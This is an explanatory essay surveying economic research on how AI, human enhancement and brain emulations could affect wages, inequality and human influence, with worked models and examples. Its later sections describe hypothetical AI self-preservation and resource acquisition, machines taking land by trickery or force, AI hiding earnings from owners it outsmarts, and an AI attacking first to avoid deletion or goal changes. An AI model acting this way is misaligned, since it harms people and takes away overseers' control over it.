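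Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments with assistants also reveal little about jobs that AI might take over completely. A company whose novices become more productive might hire more of them, or it might develop an AI that replaces them. Some early evidence on pay is encouraging. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

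### Estimates for the whole economy

Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, estimate that language models could raise total real income by 8.7 percent. In the simplest version of their model, AI changes an occupation's wage, relative to wages elsewhere, according to this formula:

percentage change in relative wage / percentage change in relative cost = (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1)

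Here σ measures how easily AI can replace workers in the occupation, ψ how strongly customers respond to a lower price, and κ how easily workers change occupations. Carpena and Galle set ψ at 1.34 and let σ range from 0.9 to 3. With κ at 4, if AI cuts an occupation's relative cost by 10 percent, its relative wage falls by about 2.8 percent when σ is 3 and rises by about 1.1 percent when σ is 0.9. If workers couldn't change occupations (κ = 1), the fall when σ is 3 would be 5.5 percent. Older workers change occupations less readily than younger ones, so they are more exposed to such losses.

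In the full model, real wages rise in every occupation, but they rise least for scientific technicians and administrative workers. According to *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, RFBerlin's summary of the study, people who did not finish high school gain the most, about 9.3 percent, which is only slightly more than the average.

Only about half of the 8.7 percent, a little over 4 percentage points, is higher income per hour of work. About 30 percent of it comes from more people having jobs and about 20 percent from longer hours. The estimate starts from an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4, a model from 2023, finished tasks 25.1 percent faster. Carpena and Galle scale this figure for other occupations by the share of tasks that language models can do. A consultant's time saving may not be a good guide to a technician's.

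Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate a much larger effect on inequality. In their model, AI can augment a task (make the worker faster), automate it (do it without the worker) or simplify it (lower the skill it requires). They asked language models to rate about 19,500 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves about a quarter of workers' time and can do 22 percent of tasks by itself. The most common change in required skill is a fall of one step on a seven-step scale.

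Average wages then rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 percent. The lowest-skilled workers gain the most, and the best-paid 1 percent gain almost nothing. Most of the increase in average wages comes from augmentation. Simplification causes the fall in inequality, which would otherwise rise slightly, but it also lowers average wages by about 3 percent because people learn less when their work is easier.

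Job advertisements offer some support for this. Since 2022, the expertise that employers ask for has fallen, relative to other occupations, in those that Althoff and Reichardt expected AI to simplify most. But their model has no unemployment and covers only wages. As a commentary in Social Europe observes, pay could become more equal while owners of capital pull further ahead of workers.

Althoff and Reichardt disagree with Hosseini and Lichtinger partly because they include the narrowing of pay within each occupation, while Hosseini and Lichtinger's simulation compares occupations. The results also depend on how much of a productivity gain workers keep. Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity of substitution between occupations' products at 1.57. If an occupation becomes 10 percent more productive and nobody changes jobs, the relative price of its output then falls by about 6 percent. Workers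 keep the other 4 percent or so until newcomers enter the occupation and compete for it. With a higher elasticity, productivity gains in well-paid occupations would increase inequality more.

These results also assume that everyone uses AI, although less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. Althoff and Reichardt estimate from 2024 survey data that the time and effort of using AI reduce a worker's output by between 22 percent, for the quickest learners, and 28 percent, for the slowest. When this reduction is included, the gap between high and low wages still narrows by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent, so other workers' losses almost cancel out the gains of low earners. The reduction should shrink as the tools become easier to use, and the average wage gain would then move back towards 28 percent.

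## Enhanced humans and emulated brains

In the first of Korinek and Stiglitz's two long-run scenarios, technology changes people's own abilities, whereas AI assistants help people produce more but leave those abilities largely unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves people's form or functioning beyond what health requires. Korinek and Stiglitz use the word more broadly, for any merging of people with machines that makes human capacities depend on the state of technology rather than on biology.

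### The enhancement race

Their argument has four premises:

1. People can buy greater intelligence.
2. The rich buy it first, because they can afford it.
3. Rivalry makes them keep buying, since anyone who stops may fall behind other rich people.
4. Everyone else has to rely on technology in the public domain, which lags behind the best.

If all four hold, the richest people could become orders of magnitude more productive than unenhanced people. Human intelligence now varies little compared with the gap between humans and the next most intelligent species, but people who buy enhancements could exceed the current human range.

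Korinek and Stiglitz compare enhancement with health care, which some countries treat as a basic right and others allocate more by ability to pay. In the United States, the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor has grown in recent decades, partly because only some people can afford costly new treatments. People in the richest countries live two thirds longer than people in the least developed ones. Societies might differ as widely in how they decide who gets enhancements.

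A gap of two thirds is very large for a lifespan, but tiny compared with the gap in the scenario. Even a country with generous health care might leave enhancement to the market. Insurers and health services often use the line between treatment and enhancement to decide what to pay for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most enhancements will probably arrive as treatments for disease, and healthy people who want them will have to pay for them themselves.

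Korinek and Stiglitz argue that once enhanced humans are far enough ahead of ordinary people, they are effectively a separate species in economic terms. Enhanced humans would affect ordinary people as intelligent machines acting on their own behalf would, by supplying far more productive labor and outbidding them for scarce resources.

The model of machine workers can also be used to find how enhanced humans affect wages. Suppose 10 of the 100 people in the earlier example become able to do the work of 11 people each. The total amount of labor doubles, just as it did when 100 machine workers arrived, so an ordinary person's wage falls from 0.60 to 0.45, while each enhanced person earns 5.0. If the capital stock then doubles, the ordinary wage returns to 0.60 and each enhanced person earns 6.6. The 90 ordinary people then receive 27 percent of output, down from 54 percent before the enhancement.

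This assumes that enhanced people do more of the same work. If they did different work that needed ordinary people's help, ordinary wages could rise. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, describe a worse possibility, in which enhanced people cooperate with one another in new and extremely productive ways that the unenhanced can't take part in. If most people were enhanced, the rest would be "the newly disabled", shut out of the most important parts of the economy much as a courthouse without ramps shuts out people in wheelchairs.

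### How fast enhancements spread

Buchanan and colleagues are nevertheless more hopeful than Korinek and Stiglitz, because many innovations have narrowed gaps between people. Cheap calculators help those who are bad at arithmetic, and cell phones have helped poor people do business. Some drugs that improve thinking work best for people who start out with lower ability. Experimenters found the same pattern with AI assistants.

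Buchanan developed the case in a 2011 book, *Beyond Humanity?*. According to Spiekermann's (2011) review, Buchanan doubts two assumptions behind the debate, that enhancements mainly benefit the person who has them and that people will have to buy them on a market. Literacy, an extremely valuable cognitive enhancement, is a counterexample to both, because most people got it from state-regulated schools and reading is more useful when others can read too. Where enhancements have such network effects, enhanced people gain from everyone else's enhancement and so have a reason to help pay for it.

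How far behind ordinary people fall depends on how quickly the best technology improves and how long they wait for it. If the best enhancement raises productivity by a constant percentage each year, then:

productivity gap = (1 + yearly improvement)^(years behind)

| Yearly improvement | Gap when 5 years behind | Gap when 20 years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 6.7 times |
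| 20% | 2.5 times | 38 times |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 5.7 times | about 1,000 times |

If others get each enhancement twenty years after its first users, roughly the life of a patent, the first users become a separate economic species only if enhancements improve about as fast as computers have, or if the wait is much longer. The gap stays constant as long as the pace of improvement and the wait do. It widens only if progress speeds up, which is the case that worries Korinek and Stiglitz. Those who wait improve as fast as the first users, so they become worse off in absolute terms only if the first users push down their wages or push up their rents.

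Patents often slow the spread of an invention by allowing its owner to charge a monopoly price. Buchanan and colleagues propose an international institute that could authorize other firms to make an important innovation without the patent holder's permission, in particular countries and for perhaps one to ten years. The institute would pay the patent holder a fair price, and the threat of authorization should usually be enough to bring prices down. If this cut the wait from 20 years to 5, and the technology improved by 10 percent a year, the gap would shrink from 6.7 times to 1.6 times. But a license would lower only the price of the invention itself, not related costs such as the surgery for a brain implant.

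Enhancements may compound existing advantages because a person's income affects how much an enhancement is worth to them as well as whether they can afford it. Suppose an upgrade costs $100,000, raises earnings by 20 percent and is obsolete after five years. Someone who earns $1 million a year recovers the cost in six months and can put later gains towards the next upgrade. Someone who earns $50,000 would need ten years, so a lender should refuse to finance the purchase. If the price fell to $20,000, the lower earner would recover the cost in two years.

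*Cognitive enhancement kept within contexts* treats unequal access as inevitable and expects people who already have an advantage to quickly gain more. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* is less certain that drugs would widen inequality, because that depends on what they cost, who can get them and whether they improve thinking. The compounding in the example also depends on the upgrade raising everyone's earnings by the same percentage. An enhancement that helped the least able most could narrow the gap even if the rich got it first.

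### Pressure to keep up

Rivalry is the premise with the most support. Korinek and Stiglitz expect it to be strongest where a few winners take most of the rewards, or where people care about their income relative to others'. Spiekermann makes the same objection to Buchanan, that success in a competition depends on being better than one's rivals, whether they are people or countries. If every applicant for ten jobs takes a drug that improves test scores by the same amount, the same ten people get the jobs and everyone has paid for the drug.

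Network effects can also pressure people to accept an enhancement. Spiekermann imagines a drug that is most useful when everybody takes it but has side effects. Refusing the drug costs a person more as more people take it. So an enhancement can reach everyone and still leave some people worse off than if nobody had invented it.

Some researchers who work on the technology share these concerns. *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* reports their views on giving healthy people implants that adjust electrical stimulation to the brain's activity. Thirty-five percent of them raised the risk of unfair advantages and greater inequality. Some also feared that if such implants became common, people would need one to compete at all.

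Sports authorities ban many drugs, but they have also tried giving everyone the same advantage. Before the Sydney Olympics, the International Olympic Committee arranged for the maker of a new, faster swimsuit to supply it to every team. A ban is harder to enforce across a whole economy. Buchanan and colleagues expect that if one country prohibited a line of research, less regulated countries would take it up, as happened with gene therapy and embryonic stem cells.

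But rivalry between countries could also widen access to enhancement. A government that feared falling behind would have a reason to enhance its whole workforce, at least until machines did the work more cheaply than enhanced people.

### What implants and embryo selection can do

Enhancement technology is still far from the scenario. Brain implants have mainly restored abilities that people had lost. In a trial that Card and colleagues reported in 2024, an implant let a man talk through a computer after the disease ALS had made his speech very hard to understand. The system identified about 97 percent of his words correctly, and he conversed at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

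Embryo selection can target traits other than disease, such as intelligence, but the gains are small. Parents who use in vitro fertilization can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the best genetic score for a trait. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing by the scores then available would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a US company, Heliospect, was offering to screen 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and advertising a gain of more than six points.

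Better genetic scores would improve embryo selection only up to a point, because siblings differ less than strangers do. If a score could predict half of all the variation in IQ, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 points. That would move an average child ahead of about 78 percent of people, a real advantage but well within the normal human range. The child would also take two decades to reach the labor market, and the parents could not redo the selection when a better test came out. Rich adults could keep overtaking one another only with something they can upgrade, such as an implant or software.

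### A worker who can be copied

Some philosophers count uploading a mind into a computer as a radical form of enhancement. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out what it might do to wages. He circulated an initial growth model as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), extended it in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, and described the resulting society in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*.

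An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail and simulate how each cell turns input signals into output signals. If the scan and the cell models were good enough, the em would do any mental task as well as the original. Hanson guesses in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that the first em might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions and the millionth copy thousands or less.

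Copying drives down the wage. Suppose an em lawyer earns $3,000 a year and the computer it runs on rents for $2,000. Anyone can rent another computer, run another copy and make $1,000. People keep doing this until the growing supply of em lawyers pushes the wage down to about $2,000. A human lawyer who does the same work at the same speed can't charge more than that.

In an interview with io9, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson breaks the wage for each type of job into three parts:

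wage = cost of running the hardware + training cost / number of trained copies + premium

The premium is the extra payoff needed to get at least two good ems to compete for that type of job. If training a lawyer costs the equivalent of $100,000 for each year of the lawyer's career, a single em lawyer must earn $102,000 a year to cover its costs. If 100 copies share the training cost, each must earn $3,000 a year, and if a million share it, each must earn about $2,000.10.

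Talent stops earning a premium for the same reason. The most gifted em is as easy to copy as any other, so its talent is no longer scarce. In a passage from the book quoted by Econlib, Hanson expects wages, though not wealth, to become much more equal, and employers to use more lawyers and fewer janitors. In the enhancement scenario, by contrast, a few people's exceptional abilities stay scarce and expensive.

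The rent on a computer depends on its price, on the interest rate and on how fast computers are getting cheaper, because the owner has to recover the loss in value. In Hanson's model:

yearly rent = price × (interest rate + yearly rate of price decline)

If the interest rate is 5 percent and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year), a computer that can replace a worker rents for about 40 percent of its price per year. At a price of $1 million, it would rent for almost $400,000 a year, and nobody would use one to replace a worker who earns $50,000. Once the price falls to about $126,000, the computer and the worker cost the same. The worker's wage then halves every two years with the price of computers, reaching about $1,600 after ten years. A jump in the interest rate to 50 percent would roughly double the rent but delay the fall in wages by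 only a little over two years.

The wage in Restrepo's model is also tied to compute but doesn't fall towards zero, because Restrepo assumes that each unit of compute keeps producing at least as much as before. In Hanson's model, by contrast, hardware keeps getting cheaper relative to everything else, and adding more of all inputs brings diminishing returns.

### Fast growth and who benefits

Output grows much faster in this economy because firms can manufacture workers. Hanson's formula for the growth rate is:

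growth = (technology growth + a × population growth + c × computer price decline) / (1 − b − c)

The weights a, b and c measure the importance of human labor, ordinary capital and computers in production. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, population growing by 1.5 percent and computer prices halving every two years, output grows by 4.3 percent a year. When computers can do all the work, the weight of human labor moves to computers, so a falls to 0 and c rises to 0.27. Output then grows by 45 percent a year, doubling every 18 months.

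People who own a constant fraction of the economy's capital see their incomes grow just as fast. Take a household that earns $50,000 in wages and spends $1,000 a year in dividends, and suppose that the dividends grow with output:

| Years after ems become competitive | Wages | Dividends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $51,000 |
| 4 | $12,500 | $6,000 | $18,500 |
| 6 | $6,300 | $14,900 | $21,100 |
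| 8 | $3,100 | $36,600 | $39,700 |
| 10 | $1,600 | $90,000 | $91,600 |

Even this household loses almost two thirds of its income before it becomes rich. A household without dividends has only $1,600 after ten years. Hanson told io9 that most people would need assets such as stocks, real estate or patents to survive, and that those without them might or might not receive charity.

Jobs that only people can do would change this. Hanson considers a case where customers value being served by a real person, so human labor keeps a weight of 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. If the weight fell from 0.25 to 0.05 overnight, wages would drop by four fifths, then grow by about 30 percent a year and recover in five or six years. A small amount of work reserved for people could therefore make most workers better off, if they could all get it.

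In another version of the model, the transition is more gradual, with computers taking over one type of job after another. In Hanson's example, they go from a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but the formulas imply that human wages fall by about a quarter.

### Objections to the em economy

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, accepts that wages would fall but attacks much of the rest. In a review on Econlib (2016), he calls the book's growth forecast its "single craziest claim". The book assumes the economy would double every month, or grow 4,000-fold in a year, which is far faster than in Hanson's own model.

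Hanson bases the figure partly on how fast machines might reproduce themselves and partly on history. Growth sped up 250-fold in the change from hunting to farming. It then sped up 60-fold between the farming era, when world output doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial era, when it doubled about every 15. A similar jump from today's rate would give a doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Caplan answers that zoning, regulation and scarce resources would slow growth, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the same argument would have ruled out the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Caplan responds on Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming new bottlenecks at an ever faster rate.

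Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third of the same size, and Caplan has the stronger argument here. But slower growth might not be better for workers. Their wages fall because copies are cheap, so bottlenecks would protect wages only if they also kept computers expensive. Their dividends, however, are large because growth is fast. If output in the table grew by 10 percent a year instead of 45, the household's income after ten years would be about $4,000.

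Caplan also expects employers to copy the most docile, hardworking people and to treat the copies as slaves, since few people would regard them as human. He says in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that if he is right, at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's book are wrong. Hanson doubts that threats of pain would get good work out of copies of the world's most productive people. He notes in IEEE Spectrum that human wages come under the same pressure whether the copies are slaves, free workers who rent their hardware, or debtors. An owner would gain little from enslaving a copy whose wage would barely cover its running costs.

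Ems might try to keep their wages up by refusing to compete. Copies of the same person would probably trust one another, and Hanson expects them to form clans that negotiate together. The blogger Bayesian Investor asks whether em wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at 50. That difference would matter a great deal to the ems, but it would only raise a human competitor's earnings from $2,000 to $3,000.

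Hanson's forecast that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI now looks wrong. He told io9 that AI experts typically saw their fields as having moved 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability in twenty years, which would put human-level AI two to four centuries away. AI systems have since learned to do a large share of cognitive work, while brain emulation remains remote. In 2024 researchers finished mapping the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. But the wage argument applies to any worker that is expensive to train and cheap to copy, including an AI model.

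Whether the typical person loses in the em economy depends on whether ems count as people. Caplan and Hanson agree, in an exchange on Econlib, that biological humans could on average live well on what they own while a far larger number of machines earned only their subsistence. If ems are people, the typical person would then be poor. The blogger Scott Alexander suspects that employers would drug and edit ems until they were no more human than a car. Hanson answers in *Alexander on Age of Em* that rest, wandering thoughts and friendships help people work well, so competition would preserve much of human nature.

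The humans' comfortable retirement also depends on the ems respecting their property. Hanson hopes they would, because ems would rely on the same laws and financial system and have social ties to humans. Caplan points out that ems would think so fast that thousands of years would pass for them in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he puts the chance in a single human year at around 40 percent, which implies about 100 generations. At the thousandfold speed that Hanson considers typical for office work, a human year would contain 40 generations of 25 years each, and the chance would be 18 percent.

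The calculation treats each generation as an independent risk, which may be too pessimistic if stable institutions last through many generations. Hanson replied only that the book offered a reasonable hope for the year or two the em era might last, and no assurance about what came afterwards. In a comment on Econlib after a debate with Caplan in October 2016, Hanson put the chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation at no more than 30 percent.

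## Autonomous machines that compete with humans for resources

In Korinek and Stiglitz's second long-run scenario, intelligent machines develop separately from humans and have their own objectives, whereas brain emulations would at least start out as copies of people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think that AI agents that need little human oversight may spread across the economy in the coming decade. Autonomy in Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario goes much further, because the machines also own property, earn income and spend it for their own ends.

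Almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system reasons to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources, because all three help it reach the goal. Machines could therefore compete with humans for resources without being conscious or hating people. Software can also take resources without having a mind. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) gives computer viruses as an example.

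### A race to multiply

Korinek set out the model behind the scenario in slides for a conference talk, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). Thomas Malthus, an English economist, argued in 1798 that a population grows until a shortage of food stops it. Korinek applies this idea to both people and machines, which supply labor and use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply. People use food and housing, while machines use electricity and silicon.

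Korinek (2019) argues in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* that machines already take a sizable part of what the economy produces. He counts consumption as spending on humans and investment as spending on machines. By this measure, humans received 68 percent of US output in 2018 and machines 18 percent, with government spending shared between them. He thinks the machines' share is higher than this because businesses record most spending on AI as a running cost rather than as investment.

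Humans and machines each have one technology for producing goods and another for turning goods into more of themselves. Machines are improving faster at both. Human biology barely changes, whereas the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. In the simplest version of the model, output is:

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

T is the fixed supply of land or energy, and α is the share of income that goes to its owners. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivity. A second equation describes how each population changes:

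next period's number = G(x) × this period's number

Here x is the amount of goods that each human or machine receives. G is 1 when this amount just covers upkeep and above 1 when there is something to spare, so machines multiply as long as they earn more than their upkeep. In the long run a machine's wage equals its upkeep. People compete for the same work, so:

human wage = machine upkeep × A_h / A_m

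If machines become twice as productive and need half as much upkeep, the human wage falls to a quarter of its earlier level.

Suppose there are 100 people and 100 units of land, land earns 20 percent of income, and a machine is as productive as a person. Each person needs 0.5 units of output a year to live. If the number of people stays the same, the formulas give:

| Machine upkeep | Output | Wage | Total rent on land | Income per person if people own all the land | Share of land they must own to survive |
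|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0.80 | 20 | 1.0 | None |
| 0.40 | 1,600 | 0.40 | 320 | 3.6 | 3% |
| 0.20 | 25,600 | 0.20 | 5,120 | 51.4 | 0.6% |

In the second row, someone with only a wage can't survive, while someone with an equal share of the land is much richer than before. In this model, who owns the land matters more than whether machines own themselves. When people own all the land, machines receive only their upkeep, and Korinek says one could call them either human property or "emancipated but broke". At the opposite extreme, machines own all the land and people have only their wages.

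Machines could come to own land by saving. While they are still scarce, they earn more than their upkeep, and a patient machine could invest the difference.

Korinek's main result is that if machines keep improving, both the human wage and the human population fall towards zero, with three exceptions:

1. People keep all the property, and machines receive only their upkeep.
2. Machines have no use for the scarce resources needed to make what people consume.
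3. Machines cannot do without something that only human labor can help produce.

The third exception disappears if machines can do all work, as Korinek and Restrepo assume in their models of full automation.

Korinek calls it a fallacy that machines need human customers, because machines could produce the electricity, chips and buildings that other machines buy. In his 2019 slides, he compares people to horses, which lived in symbiosis with humans for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms. The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that people, unlike horses, can own land and other resources.

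### From cheap goods to expensive land

The early stages could look like ordinary economic progress. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI entities to compete at first mainly for things that matter little to most people, such as silicon. People without useful skills would already be losing income, but humanity as a whole would gain from trading with very productive machines. Patent holders, skilled programmers and others with assets or skills that the machines needed would gain the most.

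As the machines multiplied, they would also bid up the prices of land and energy. Suppose a household's wage still buys as many manufactured goods as before, but land and energy, which made up 30 percent of the cost of its usual basket, become ten times as expensive. A basket that used to cost 100 now costs 70 + 300 = 370. The wage buys only 27 percent as much of the basket as before, so the real wage has fallen by about 73 percent.

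The loss is smaller if the household can use less land and energy. If it spends 30 percent of its budget on them whatever they cost, its real wage falls by about half. But a household can only cut back so far, because everyone needs food and somewhere to live.

Eventually many people's incomes would no longer cover the cost of living, and the population would shrink. Korinek and Stiglitz think this would happen even without starvation if couples decided that they couldn't give children the space, education and prospects they want for them. If women have 1.5 children on average instead of the 2.1 that keep a population steady, each generation is about 29 percent smaller than the last. After five generations, less than a fifth of the population is left. Many rich countries already have birth rates this low for other reasons, so a shrinking population would not be evidence that machines were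 crowding people out.

### Ownership, scarcity and law

The scenario assumes that machines own themselves, that land and energy stay scarce, and that property law survives. If people own the machines instead, the profits go to those owners, who may not be typical people. A household with no property pays the same electricity bill whether it competes with a self-owned AI or with a billionaire's data center. Trammell and Patel expect ownership to be extremely unequal, in which case human ownership would do little for most people.

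Owners also might not receive everything their machines earn. If an owner can't judge a very intelligent machine's work, the machine may be able to keep some of the proceeds, much as managers can enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. Korinek suggests this is one way machines could start to accumulate property even though the law gave them none.

He sees large technology companies as forerunners of such machines, because they gather wealth while their shareholders have little control. The Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports that these companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, and that the specialized labor they need was becoming more expensive. This is weak evidence for the scenario, because any technology boom raises spending and wages in the industry, and the profits of these companies still belong to people.

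Scarcity could ease if AI helped expand supplies. If the price of land and energy only doubled, the household in the example would lose 23 percent of its real wage instead of 73 percent. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI might remove one resource limit after another. They estimate that people use about 0.1 percent of the energy Earth receives from the sun, though the true figure is closer to 0.01 percent.

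If machines multiplied so quickly that their energy use doubled every two years, they would use up even a ten-thousandfold increase in the energy supply in about 27 years. Energy from space could postpone the shortage, but it would not create more land on Earth.

Property law helps people only while they can enforce it. Korinek and Stiglitz note that the most intelligent have not always decided who owned what, and that people could threaten to switch off an AI's computers. But if the gap in intelligence became too large, humans could no more enforce their rights against machines than a two-year-old could against adults. Machines could then take land by trickery or force instead of buying it.

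### Land that people cannot sell

If the law holds, people could protect themselves by keeping some land and energy permanently in human hands. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI. The household in the example would lose nothing if it owned the land and energy in its basket, because it would not have to buy them at the higher price. Energy gets used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year. Alternatively, they could receive a regular income that rises with the prices of land and energy.

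The reservation would have to forbid sales to AI entities because people would be tempted to sell. They may be less patient than machines, and machines may earn more from the same land. For an owner who expects a constant rent forever:

value of land = yearly rent / discount rate

Suppose a plot of land earns a rent of 3 a year. It is worth 60 to a person with a discount rate of 5 percent and 300 to a more patient machine with a discount rate of 1 percent. If the machine can earn 6 a year from the plot instead of 3, the plot is worth 600 to it. Both sides would be happy with a price of 150. But if the seller spends the money, the seller's children inherit neither the land nor the proceeds.

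A ban on sales would also stop owners who have good reasons to sell, and machines might make much better use of the land. Short leases could solve part of this problem by letting people collect the higher rent and still get the land back. The law would need to limit the length of these leases, since a 500-year lease has almost the same effect as a sale.

A ban on sales also doesn't help people who own no land, so a reservation would have to give them some, though it might not need to be much. In the table, 3 percent of the land keeps everyone alive when machine upkeep is 0.40, and 0.6 percent is enough when it is 0.20. But the rent on that smaller share is three times as high, so machines and their owners would have more reason to try to acquire it.

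### Losing influence without losing property

Owners have not always kept their power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They argue that humanity could lose its influence in a similar way, even if every AI did what its owner asked and none planned to take over.

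In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs people willing to carry out orders. AI could end this dependence through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable. For example, companies that kept close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, so managers would hand more and more decisions to AI.

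Suppose ordinary savers own every company through their pension funds, and AI systems manage both the companies and the funds. Each company buys as much electricity as is profitable, and each fund invests wherever returns are highest. Savers might all prefer lower electricity bills to higher dividends. But if one fund made its companies buy less electricity, companies owned by other funds would buy it instead. The savers could ask the government to limit how much electricity companies buy, but the companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying against the limit.

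Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well from dividends or government payments, but most economic activity serves the operation of AI systems and people have little say in it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently rich economy, because AI outbids them for land and energy or because companies stop producing what people need.

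Redistribution could prevent this poverty while making people more dependent on the state. A government that taxes its citizens' wages needs them to be productive and cooperative, whereas one that taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income would have economic power over them, much as governments with large oil revenues do today. A human reservation has the same weakness, since it depends on a government continuing to enforce it.

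Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback in which each loss of human influence leads to the next, but Jedlička argues that they ignore feedback in the other direction. People who see their position worsening can organize, change their attitudes and put pressure on governments. He also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

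Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people might fail to stop the process. Surveillance and automated police could make protest less effective, and strikes would do little harm to an economy that didn't need workers. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing for the early stages, when people still have this leverage, and the outcome may depend on whether they act before they lose it.

AI could also help people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests in decisions too fast or complex for them to follow. Such delegates could solve the savers' problem by negotiating a limit that binds all the funds. Other suggestions include mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenues and restrictions on what AI may own. Kulveit and colleagues see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because countries that gave up the economic benefits could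 fall behind others.

### Property rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. Their main concern is violent conflict rather than low wages.

Under current law an AI is property, and its owner can delete it or change its goals. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's may therefore have little to lose by attacking first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to strike before it comes. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with the following payoffs:

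| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and receive 1,000 each, although each would receive 3,000 if neither attacked. A peace agreement wouldn't solve this, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other.

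However, courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, more than a successful surprise attack would. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines could deter it from breaking the law.

The calculation gives distant trades the same value as trades today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth over 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an infinite number of trades adds up to less than 5,000. With one trade a week, that is a discount rate of only about 3 percent a year. An AI that expected its owner to replace it soon might discount the future much more heavily. Even without discounting, a side that expects an attack does better to attack, so each side must trust the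 other to keep trading.

Trade also requires people to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which could make it worthwhile for AI to hire people even if it did every job better. They admit this depends on which resource AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it can pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need those chips to live. If it is short of energy, it would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope a very capable AI would end the energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion power.

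This is close to the second exception in Korinek's model, in which people survive if machines don't need the same scarce resources. If machines do need them, people can become poor even if trade continues. In the second row of the land example, machines would hire people at a wage of 0.40, but a person needs 0.50 to live.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AI some rights that people have, including the rights to reproduce, to improve itself and to keep its activities private. A ban on copying would slow the Malthusian race, because machines could not turn their earnings directly into more machines. But the ban would have to cover companies too, since they would also profit from making more copies. The law could combine AI property rights with a human reservation by letting machines own money and computers but not the land and energy set aside for people.

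AI might still use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer had a reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein respond that the law could make AI's rights conditional on not building up the ability to harm people. They add that without rights, conflict with moderately powerful AI is practically certain, so in the worst case rights would only delay it. This reply depends on their assumption that developers will fail to give AI goals compatible with human interests or to keep it under control. If developers succeeded, AI property rights would do little for safety and could create the competing owners that Korinek and Stiglitz warn about.

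## Three scenarios for the United States to 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of September 2026, Korinek and colleagues work out what would happen to output, wages and unemployment in the United States from 2026 to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. In the paper, AI spreads through office work during this period, while robots make no rapid progress. They do not assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

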